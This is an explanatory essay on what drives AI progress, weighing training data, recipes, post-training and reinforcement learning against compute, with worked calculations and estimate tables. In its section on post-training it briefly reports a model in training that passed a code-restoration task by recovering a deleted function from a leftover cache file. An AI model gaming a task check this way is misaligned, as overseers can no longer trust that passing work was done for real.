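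Spending on data is easier to check. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply labelled data, each have yearly revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from big labs. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes infers that expert data must be improving the best models, since companies would not otherwise spend billions of dollars a year on it.

That shows only that the data helps. Labs spend much more on researchers and compute for experiments than on the data. One sceptical estimate is that AI progress would be less than 25 percent slower if each company spent only about $100 million a year on human-made examples. This estimate is also a judgement and covers only what labs pay people to write or label. Inventing a better filter for web pages counts as research, so data could still matter a lot even if the estimate is right.

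Millidge also proposed settling the question by training old and new architectures on old and new datasets, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

### Seven recipes and seven datasets

An experiment published in September 2026 did this on a small scale. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one published training recipe and one public collection of text, or corpus. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a fully open model, and differ in architecture, optimizer and settings. The earliest corpus, OpenWebText, contains web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, contains pages that a trained classifier selected from much larger scrapes of the web.

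The training budgets ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget, the experimenters trained models of several sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on unseen text from its own corpus. Every model used GPT-2's tokenizer and passages of up to 2,048 tokens. Comparing models from different corpora by loss would be unfair, because each has an advantage on text like its training data, so the experimenters used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions.

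| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute-equivalent gain | Gain per year (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| New recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× (1.19–1.29) |
| New corpus | 12.0× | 1.51× (1.45–1.57) |
| Both, if the gains multiplied | 44× | 1.88× |
| Both, as measured | 15× | 1.57× (1.49–1.65) |

Data brought a 12.0-fold gain and the recipes a 3.7-fold gain. On a log scale, data accounts for 66 percent of the combined gain and the recipes for 34 percent. The headline result, that data brought 3.24 times as much gain as the recipes, is a ratio of the two multipliers, which exaggerates the difference.

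A bigger problem is that changing the corpus and the recipe together brought only a third of the gain that multiplying their separate gains would predict. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 combination, the new recipe adds a factor of only 1.25 once the lab has the new corpus (15/12), and the new corpus adds a factor of about 4 once the lab has the new recipe (15/3.7). Data therefore has the larger log share of the measured total in either order, with 92 percent if it is counted first and 52 percent if it is counted last. Its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 72 percent.

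The experimenters nevertheless describe the two gains as mostly independent. They tried all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and modeled each score as the sum of one number for the recipe and one for the corpus. This model explains 88 percent of the variation in scores.

Both findings can be true, because points on a test don't convert into compute at a fixed rate. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then

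gain = 10^(points added / points per tenfold increase in compute)

where the second number describes the improved model. Suppose that a new corpus adds 5.4 points, a new recipe adds 2.8, and the two together add exactly 8.2. If every model gains 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the corpus is worth a factor of 12, the recipe 3.6 and the combination 44. But if the model with both improvements gains 7 points per tenfold increase, the combination is worth only 10^(8.2/7), or 15. A smaller cut in its compute is enough to bring it back down to the old score.

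These numbers are invented, and the real curves may differ for other reasons. The 88 percent also describes the whole grid, with one training run per combination. The 15-fold gain depends on two opposite corners, and a sum can fit the 49 scores well overall but still be wrong at a corner.

### How far the result reaches

At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText, the smallest corpus, has around 9 billion tokens, so no run had to repeat data. The experiment therefore does not measure one of the main advantages of newer corpora, that large models can train on them without repeating the same data many times.

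Other effects of scale could shrink data's share of the gains. The experimenters suspect that junk text harms large models less than small ones, because large models have enough capacity to learn what matters as well. Strict filtering also leaves less text to train on. If a lab wants to train on 20 trillion tokens and its filter keeps 2 trillion, the model has to go through them ten times, which can be worse than a single pass through a larger, messier collection. The experimenters estimate that leading labs train on up to 100 times as much text as Chinchilla's ratio recommends, so these labs would run into this problem early.

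The recipes are probably worth more than the measured 3.7-fold gain. Much of the work on architecture since 2019 went into keeping large runs from failing. A change to normalization that keeps a huge model's training stable brings little benefit to a small model that would have trained stably anyway. The shared tokenizer and fixed passage length also hide any gains from better tokenizers or longer contexts. These limits may partly explain why the combined gain is only 15-fold over six years, while the 2.6-fold yearly growth from Ho and colleagues' regression would give about 300-fold.

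The choice of test also affected the results. The Pile, a corpus from 2020, did worse than the older OpenWebText. The Pile combines 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary debates, and few of them help with everyday multiple-choice questions in English. A lab building a coding assistant might well have ranked The Pile above OpenWebText.

DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, on HellaSwag with about a tenth of their compute. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reader's reply to Byrnes, presents this as a large gain without distillation or benchmark-like text. Byrnes answered that the data could still explain it, because Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much book text as the Pile, which both later families used. The new result, in which the Pile did poorly,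 makes that explanation more likely, although DeepMind may also have tuned its models better.

The experiment doesn't test Millidge's claims about synthetic text and human experts. Most of its corpora are selections from the same web crawl, and better selection can improve a corpus only so far. The experimenters warn that progress in pretraining could stall if it comes mainly from better filtering and synthetic text can't provide further gains.

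No stall is visible so far. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 base models, tested on a fixed sample from the company's own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The trend alone is not enough to identify the cause, because more or better code in the training text would lower the loss on this test, but so would a larger model or a better architecture.

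### Better text or better use of it?

Gundlach thinks that developers gained more from using text properly than from improving it. Karpathy's reproduction of the largest version of GPT-2 matched the original's HellaSwag score with fewer than 30 billion training tokens instead of an estimated 100 billion, a reduction of 3 to 4 times. For the smallest version, the reduction was around 10 times. These figures don't isolate the effect of better text, because the training methods also differed. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same pages many times, and probably with a poor balance between model size and data. The new models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, usually in a single pass and with a better balance. Gundlach guesses that better text alone, with the amount held fixed, accounts for a factor of 2 to 4.

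In the 2026 experiment, the newest corpus brought a 12-fold gain even though the model size was suited to each corpus and none of the runs should have needed to repeat text. On these benchmarks, at least, the choice of pages seems to matter more than Gundlach supposed. The gap may be smaller at other budgets. Gundlach describes training curves for FineWeb, a web corpus from 2024, in which better text saves a lot of training at first, then a roughly constant amount, and then more again as runs get longer.

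The two accounts disagree more about recipes than about data. Gundlach puts the gain from data and its use together at about 10-fold, close to the experiment's 12. But in the NanoGPT speedrun, where every contestant uses the same data, Gundlach finds a gain of roughly 30-fold since GPT-2, compared with 3.7-fold for the published recipes. With the speedrun figure, data would account for only 40 percent of the total gain on a log scale. Neither set of recipes is ideal for the comparison. Speedrunners tune one small model for one target, with some tricks that probably won't work at larger scales, while the developers of OLMo-2 wanted a recipe for much bigger models. Whether data mattered most therefore depends on which recipes are taken as "the best methods of 2025".

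More direct evidence also suggests that models leave much of their text unused. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) let models look up passages from their pretraining dataset while they answered MMLU, an older version of the MMLU-Pro exam. On average across five models, this improved scores as much as using 4.9 times the pretraining compute would have. For the largest model, it was equivalent to 2.9 times the compute. The gain came from better use of an existing dataset, but part of it came from passages that the model had not seen in training, and the lookups take extra compute with every question.

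### One filter, many multipliers

In 2024, DataComp-LM turned the search for better text into a contest with fixed training recipes, in which researchers could change only the dataset. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) later measured how much compute the project's best-known filter, DCLM-Baseline, saves compared with no filtering:

| Starting collection | Smallest gain on any benchmark | Average | Largest gain on any benchmark |
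|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-RefinedWeb | 1.0× | 2.6× | 10.2× |
| Nemotron-CC | 0.9× | 1.9× | 3.3× |

This filter's gain ranged from none to tenfold, depending on the benchmark. The method with the highest average gain in the paper chose its training text to suit the evaluation benchmarks. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) also selects text for particular tasks, and reports average gains of 1.27 to 2.42 times over rival methods. Its largest gain on a single benchmark was 3.7 times over random selection.

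Millidge expects this pattern, comparing models to a pupil coached for years for one kind of exam, and their progress to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores during the twentieth century. Millidge suggests that Llama 2 would probably beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody uses as a test.

This also explains part of the conflict with studies based on loss. A filter that removes spam and badly formatted pages can raise a model's exam scores without making it any better at predicting ordinary web text. Better data may therefore raise benchmark scores a great deal over a period in which it does little to lower loss. Gundlach finds the data view more convincing for specialized tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems.

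How much it matters that models are trained for benchmarks depends on whether their skills carry over to untested tasks. In a discussion hosted by Patel, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Millidge imagines models that master everything people put into a benchmark but still fail in the real world. Millidge considers this unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some skills that generalize.

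Better training data can also have a large effect on models that answer questions about images. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) changed only the data, keeping the architecture, recipe and compute the same, and accuracy rose by 11.7 percentage points across 20 public benchmarks. The paper also reports nearly matching some rivals with up to 150 times less training compute, but those rivals had extensive post-training and differed in other ways, so that result is much weaker evidence of the effect of data than the 11.7-point gain.

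A gain at one budget might still disappear with longer training. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) distinguishes data that raises the best performance a model can reach from data that only gets it there sooner. It warns that the advantage of curated data can be surprisingly fragile in careful comparisons. If a filter only speeds up learning, a lab that trains long enough will get the same result without it. Small, short experiments would then overstate the filter's value to labs that train far beyond Chinchilla's ratio.

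### The teacher's compute

Distillation makes data look more productive than it is when the compute used to train the teacher isn't counted. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that the best distilled student always has a higher loss than the best model trained directly on text if the compute budget includes the teacher's training. Distillation saves compute only if the lab already has a teacher or will use one for many students.

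Suppose a student model needs 10²² FLOP to reach a certain score with a teacher's help and 5 × 10²² without it. This fivefold reduction, which looks like a gain from better data, saves 4 × 10²² FLOP per student. If the teacher took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the lab has to train 25 such students before the savings equal the compute used for the teacher. Many labs would have trained the teacher anyway, as a product, so they should count only the student's additional compute when deciding whether to train one. But an explanation of progress also has to count the large training run behind the student, as in the case of Minitron 4B.

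The same thing happens when a model writes training text. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. A teacher with 70 billion parameters that writes a trillion tokens uses

2 × 70 billion × 1 trillion = 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP

A student with 7 billion parameters then trains on them once, using

6 × 7 billion × 1 trillion = 4.2 × 10²² FLOP

The usual count of training compute includes only the second figure, 23 percent of the total, and even the total leaves out the teacher's own training. Several students can train on the same text, which reduces the generation compute per student. But if a lab moves from web pages to synthetic text and records only the student's FLOP, some of its growth in compute will appear as progress in data.

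## The view that post-training became the main driver

A lab can release better products from the same pretrained model. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI did this for about 18 months, building o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o. If so, nearly all the improvement in that period came after pretraining. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Anson Ho and Arden Berg) suggests that o3 may have started from the newer GPT-4.1 instead.

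Composer 2.5, a model from the programming-tools company Cursor, is a cleaner example. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, it is built on Kimi K2.5, the same open model as its predecessor, Composer 2, but works better on long tasks and follows complex instructions more reliably.

The timing also roughly fits. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* dates the speedup in its capabilities index to April 2024, five months before OpenAI's first reasoning model. If that date is right, something else started the acceleration. Kourabi and Patel add that Google, Anthropic and xAI still gained a lot from bigger pretraining runs, so OpenAI is the strongest example for this view but not a typical one.

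### How a fixed model can score higher

A pretrained model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper does. Instruction tuning trains it on requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training makes the first model more likely to give the kind of answer people prefer.

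A program can grade solutions to problems with checkable answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) had a model write 16 solutions to each maths problem in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They scored each solution by its reward minus the average reward for that problem. If 4 of the 16 are right, a right one scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and a wrong one scores 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.

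Other methods don't change the weights. A transformer does a roughly fixed number of calculation steps per token, so writing out intermediate results gives it more steps before it answers. Tools such as calculators and search engines supply what the weights lack. *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI’s o1 and DeepSeek’s R1 transformed the industry* reports that o4-mini with tools scored 17.7 percent on a hard technical test, over 3 points more than without them. Scaffolding is an ordinary program that calls the model repeatedly, stores its notes and feeds back the results of its actions.

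### What the techniques were worth in 2023

Davidson and colleagues counted all of these as "post-training enhancements", including the ones that involve no training. They relied on published results and ran no experiments. For each technique, they looked for results in which a small model with the technique beat a larger one without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is a lower bound on the compute-equivalent gain.

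In one case, a small version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each school maths problem, and a copy trained as a grader picked the best. This beat the full GPT-3, which had used 26 times as much compute and was trained on the same problems but had no grader. Where no such comparison between models was available, Davidson and colleagues assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. For example, training a grader on every step of a solution, instead of only the final answer, added 8 points on a test where 200 times the compute added 20. Under that assumption, the gain is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much compute.

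| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on several tests | None | 10× |
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | Over 20 on facts and maths, none on translation | 0.1% | 1× |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on school maths | 0.05% | 200× |
| LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on programming | None | 80× |
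| InstructGPT (instruction tuning and human feedback) | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% | 1× |

Epoch AI summarizes the gain from each technique as usually 5 to 30 times. InstructGPT's gain of 3,900 times is far outside that range. It is the product of a gain of over 30 times from instruction tuning and over 130 times from human feedback, as judged by people comparing answers. Since the training directly optimized for such judgements, the figure is weak evidence of gains in other abilities.

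A large gain can also mean that extra pretraining barely helps on a particular test. The straight-line method gives a gain of 1.2 million on a set of competition problems for a model that was trained on mathematical papers and took a majority vote among its answers. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high. They also warn that researchers tend to publish comparisons that make their technique look good, and that several gains on the same task probably can't be multiplied together.

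### A tenfold gain from reasoning

Ho and Berg applied the same measure to reasoning models. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much pretraining compute a GPT model would need to match a reasoning model's score. The gain is that amount divided by GPT-4o's compute. It is about 9 for o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Estimates for other tests and models range from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10 on GPQA and two sets of maths problems. The reasoning models probably took less than 20 percent more training compute than the models they were built from.

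The curve may understate the gain because it attributes all of the improvement in later GPT models to compute, when those models also had better methods. With methods held fixed, GPT-4o would have needed even more compute to catch up.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also writes 2 to 3 times as many tokens per answer as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking multiplies that by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg compare the new model with and without extended thinking, and attribute about half of the gain, on a log scale, to training and half to longer thinking. A tenfold gain would then be the product of two gains of about 3.2 times each. They assume that Claude 3.7 is Claude 3.5 with reasoning training, which Anthropic hasn't said.

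Reasoning does not help with every task. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, while scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. It helped little with creative writing or with guessing where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI's index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of earlier data. Labs can check answers in maths and programming automatically, which makes those subjects easier to train on, and benchmarks overrepresent such tasks for the same reason.

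### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning?

Few public figures exist for the share of training compute that goes to post-training, and they vary widely. Khatri and colleagues put reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 3.75 percent of pretraining compute. Kourabi and Patel estimate about 5 percent for Alibaba's Qwen models and under 5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord reads a chart from xAI as showing that Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

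Cursor's figures are higher still, but the available accounts are secondhand. According to the marketing agency Digital Applied, post-training Composer 1.5 used more compute than pretraining its base model. Creeta, in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, cites a launch graphic in which Cursor's own training accounts for about 85 percent of Composer 2.5's total compute.

| Model | Later training relative to pretraining | What it covers |
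|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | Reinforcement learning |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Under 5% | Post-training |
| Qwen | About 5% | Post-training |
| Grok 4 | About 100% | Reinforcement learning |
| Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | Post-training |
| Composer 2.5 | About 570% | All of Cursor's training |

The last figure (85/15) isn't purely post-training, because Cursor first continues pretraining on code-heavy text. Cursor also started from another developer's model and specializes in one kind of work, so its shares are a poor guide to those of a lab that trains its own base models.

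Reinforcement learning's share of a lab's budget can also be much larger than its share of training compute, measured in FLOP. Its chips spend much of their time generating answers, which uses them less efficiently than pretraining does. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* assumes utilization of 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. At the midpoints, a lab that divides its chip-hours equally between the two does a third of its FLOP in reinforcement learning.

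### Why post-training is hard to separate

Post-training itself uses compute and data, the two main competing explanations for progress. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one kind of task, an AI agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model being trained has to restore it so that the program's tests pass again. These tasks are training data, just as pages of text are. They can also reward the wrong behavior. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's details from a leftover cache file.

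Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of imitation websites, at about $20,000 each, for training agents. They also describe how researchers filtered 450,000 proposed code changes down to 21,336 usable tasks. A study could reasonably count the filtering as better data, the tasks as more data and the training on them as more compute, which would leave little to credit to post-training as a separate category.

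The base model is also hard to separate from post-training. OpenAI feeds material from its post-training projects back into "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and post-training. One reason Ho and Berg didn't estimate DeepSeek's gain is that DeepSeek-V3, the base model for the reasoning model R1, had already learned from an earlier version of R1. Comparing V3 with R1 would miss the part of the gain already built into V3.

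Post-training also works better on a stronger base model. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering the pretraining loss improved the results of later reinforcement learning. Ho suspects that human feedback and reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* quotes Dario Amodei explaining that Anthropic's founders scaled models up because the earlier ones weren't smart enough for training on human feedback. Much of the gain thus comes from the interaction between the two stages, but comparing a base model with its post-trained version attributes all of it to post-training.

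### When a change raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues measured how performance grows during reinforcement learning, in experiments that took more than 400,000 chip-hours. Most used a model with 8 billion parameters and maths problems. They fitted this curve to the share of solutions that were right on 1,000 problems kept out of training:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

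Some changes mostly made training faster. Letting the chips that write solutions and the chips that update the model work without waiting for each other raised B but barely changed A. Other changes raised the ceiling, A. The two groups of chips run different software, and rounding makes the probabilities they compute differ slightly. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Larger batches and longer solutions slowed early progress but raised the ceiling.

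A higher ceiling has an awkward effect on compute-equivalent gain. Solving the curve for C gives

C = M × ((R − R₀)/(A − R))^(1/B)

If two recipes differ only in their ceilings, the gain from the better one at a target score R is

gain = ((A_new − R)/(A_old − R))^(1/B)

With ceilings of 52 and 61 percent and an assumed B of 2, the same improvement gives these gains:

| Target score | Compute-equivalent gain |
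|---|---|
| 40% | 1.3× |
| 50% | 2.3× |
| 51% | 3.2× |
| 51.9% | 9.5× |
| 52% or more | No finite value |

The ceilings are uncertain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling short of a perfect score. Both fit its data very well, because the plateau usually appears only late in training. In maths, predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit. They were less reliable in coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues' largest test also only doubled the compute, from 50,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. A gain that is infinite under the S-shaped curve may be large but finite under the straight line.

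Even if performance rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, a better training recipe can make that line steeper. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Khatri and colleagues' final recipe has more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used. If the slope were exactly twice as steep, an improvement that takes 100 times the compute with the new recipe would take 10,000 times with the old one. The factor by which the new recipe reduces the compute needed grows in direct proportion to the compute spent, so no single multiplier describes the gain.

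It is also hard to tell how much each change contributed. When Khatri and colleagues removed components from the finished recipe one at a time, the ceiling hardly changed, even when they removed the 32-bit fix that had added 9 points to a weaker recipe. The other components apparently made up for the missing fix. But on a larger model, removing it hurt performance.

### Gains without a compute equivalent

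In some cases, no amount of further pretraining would have let an older network match the new result. A model that accepts only text can't inspect a photograph. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, so it couldn't compare the first and last chapters of a novel.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts human feedback, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and multimodality (handling images or sound as well as text) in a category that can't really be expressed as efficiency. That is right for images but too broad for human feedback and reinforcement learning. InstructGPT and o1 both have measured gains on tests where an ordinary model can compete, and only harder uses, where an ordinary model can't compete, lack a finite efficiency figure.

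| Ability | Could more of the old pretraining match it? | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Short exam questions | Often, as with the tenfold gain on GPQA | Compute-equivalent gain |
| Following instructions | Partly, since a large model can imitate examples in its prompt | A lower bound, with the largest model tested |
| Very long texts | Only if a search tool can find the relevant passage | Scores at each length |
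| Images | Not from text alone | Newly possible tasks |
| Long tasks with many steps | Sometimes, with a scaffold | Success rates with the same tools and time |

Even a finite gain may correspond to a training run that no lab could do. Ho and Berg point out that there isn't enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than today's, and that synthetic text would probably change how performance scales. In that case, "a thousand times more compute" only measures the size of the gain, because a lab couldn't have chosen to scale up pretraining that far instead.

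Davidson and colleagues left out the gain for several scaffolds because an unaided model couldn't attempt the tasks. They suggest comparing two agents instead, which gives a finite number but omits the step that made agents possible.

The best solution is probably to report the speedup on tasks that both generations can do and count the newly solvable ones separately, as Koch and colleagues did for mathematical solvers. A Shapley value calculated on success rates also avoids infinite values. But if a task requires both a strong base model and post-training, saying so is more informative than giving each half the credit.

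### Does post-training add anything new?

Sceptics argue that post-training mostly draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining. The way reinforcement learning works partly supports this. If a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and each reward is compared with their average, the model learns nothing when all 16 are wrong, because every reward equals the average. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has about a 15 percent chance of getting at least one of 16 attempts right. At 0.01 percent, the chance is about 0.16 percent. Training can therefore make an occasional success reliable, but it rarely gets started on problems the model almost never solves.

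Sampling a model many times can reveal a lot of ability that otherwise goes unused. Davidson and colleagues cite results from AlphaCode, a programming system, in which a 300-million-parameter model that wrote a million candidate programs per problem beat a 9-billion-parameter model that wrote a thousand. The larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train. The smaller one could evidently write correct programs, but only very rarely, and the system had to pick them out.

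Supporters of this view reply that the limit moves during training. Once a model has learned to solve easier problems, it may occasionally solve harder ones, and it can then learn from those successes. Cursor chooses and creates harder tasks throughout a run for this reason. Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL, in which about 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning led a 1.5-billion-parameter model to strategies that its base model hadn't shown. It is hard to prove that a base model would never find a strategy, since it might do so in a million more attempts. But where nobody can check the attempts, an ability that works once in a million tries is useless, and making it reliable is a real gain in capability.

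Ord is sceptical for a different reason, arguing that most of the improvement comes from thinking longer. Using Ho and Berg's data for the two Claude models, Ord finds only a modest benefit from training when the number of tokens is held fixed, and a much larger benefit from writing about 30 times as many tokens. Ho and Berg find an even split partly because the new model writes 2 to 3 times as many tokens even without extended thinking, and they count the effect of those tokens as training. Neither split settles the matter, because training and longer reasoning also interact. The training allowed the model to make good use of long reasoning.

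Ord also uses OpenAI's published charts to compare the gains from more compute per answer with those from more reinforcement learning. Using 100 times the compute per answer raised o1's score on a maths competition from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times the reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Ord concludes that going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning. A chart for o1 and o3 that covers a wider range supports this, as scores rose from 26 to 88 percent when reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold. Such increases were practical only while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training.

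Epoch AI replies that these slopes come from a few points on charts for early models, and that better recipes have probably steepened them since. Reaching a given score also gets cheaper. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, which cost roughly a third as much after allowing for its higher price per token. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that the gains come largely with longer outputs, but notes that reinforcement learning has also let models do tasks that earlier ones couldn't do with any amount of thinking. It adds that models are quickly getting better at problems they have to solve without writing out any steps, and that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the cause.

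## Whether past models can reveal the rate of progress

Most estimates of how fast methods improve come from models that developers built for other purposes, because few researchers can afford to train large models just to compare them. Since 2024, these estimates have ranged from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year. Over three years, the compute needed for a given result would fall 27-fold at the low rate and 216,000-fold at the high one.

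### Tracking the cheapest model

One approach is to choose a level of capability and track the least training compute that any model has used to reach it. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute does this for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher takes compute figures from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.

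Between January and September 2025, six models in turn set the record for reaching a score of 40 on that index with the least compute. A line fitted to those records falls by 1.22 orders of magnitude a year, which means the compute required falls by a factor of about 16.5 each year.

Scher repeated this for twelve scores and got yearly savings from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, with a median of 16-fold. A weighted average on a log scale, with the weights set by judgement, was 57-fold.

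Two of Alibaba's models serve as a check. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B, released 7.5 months earlier, with 11 times less training compute, which implies that the training compute needed fell about 46-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length, and wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Some of the compute saved in training was therefore used to run the model instead. This can't offset the whole saving, since the two base models also scored about the same before reasoning training.

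### Fitting a formula to compute and date

The alternative is to fit one formula to many models at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65 on its capability scale. One of its regressions predicts a model's capability from its training compute and release date. At fixed compute, capability rises 0.37 points a year. The published results imply that ten times the compute adds about 0.284 points, so a year of better methods is equivalent to

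10^(0.37/0.284) = 20 times the compute

The paper's main method instead measures the effect of compute within three families of Llama models, and gets 6-fold. A further version measures it across all models together and gets 2.7-fold. Most of the disagreement comes from that one slope, as a rough calculation shows. The best models gain 0.55 points a year while training compute grows about 5-fold. If k is the number of points that ten times the compute adds, then

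yearly saving = 10^(0.55/k) / 5

The power of ten is the growth in effective compute needed to explain the rise in capability, and dividing it by 5 removes the growth in actual compute.

| How the slope was estimated | k | Rough calculation | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across all models | 0.507 | 2.4× | 2.7× |
| Within Llama families | 0.387 | 5.3× | 6× |
| Regression that includes the date | 0.284 | 17× | 20× |

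The slope across all models is probably too steep, because it includes the effect of newer models' better methods as well as their greater compute. Including the date is meant to correct this, but compute has risen over time, so the effects of compute and date are hard to separate, as in the 2024 regression.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measure capability by METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, 1 percent more training compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45 percent. METR found that the horizon doubled every seven months. If the same relationship holds, that would take about 14-fold growth in effective compute a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker attribute about 3.5-fold a year to better methods, including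 some post-training. Their 0.45 percent estimate is based on only two model families, and they inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores.

### The spread of estimates

Anson Ho reviewed these studies in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. Ho's best guess for the rate of progress, including post-training, is 10-fold a year, though Ho admits that the number might change from day to day.

| Source | Saving per year | Range |
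|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), pretraining only | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 1.9–37× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Llama slopes | 6× | 1–50× |
| The same paper, cheapest models | 10× | 2–400× |
| The same paper, regression on date | 20× | 7–40× |
| MIRI, cheapest models | 16× or 57× | 2–200× around a best guess of 20× |
| Anson Ho's best guess | 10× | 2–50× |

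The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because some are 95 percent confidence intervals, the last two are 80 percent intervals based on judgement, and others are the spread between results. The interval for the 2024 study is wider than the original because it uses updated data.

Ho doubts that so many approaches would show rapid progress by coincidence. But the studies of recent models all rely on Epoch AI's compute figures and cover many of the same models, so they could share errors.

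Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of its work up to September 2026, includes no revision of Ho's estimate. In October, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and got about 2.5-fold, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. This measures a somewhat different quantity, because its main input is the fall in compute needed to run a model, not to train one.

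### What happens when labs choose their own budgets

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the 2024 regression assumes all labs have equally good methods in any given year. But some labs have better methods than others, and a lab's methods may influence how much compute it decides to use. More data of the same kind would not fix this problem.

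To keep the algebra short, Whitfill considers only training data and leaves out the unavoidable loss. Let ε be a lab's unrecorded advantage over the average lab that year. With D for training tokens, Y for the year and q for the yearly rate of progress, the scaling law becomes

ln L = ln B − b ln D − bq(Y − Y₀) − bε

A regression estimates the multiplier on ln D, which is b, and the multiplier on the year, which is bq. Dividing bq by b gives the rate of progress. Since nobody records ε, the regression has to leave it out. This would be harmless if ε were unrelated to D, but labs test their methods in small runs before they decide how large a run to pay for. The error in the estimated rate is then

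error = −(q + g) × s / (V + s)

Here g is the yearly growth of ln D, and V is how much ln D varies around that trend. The covariance s is positive if labs with better methods also use more data, and negative if they use less. The formula assumes that V + s is positive.

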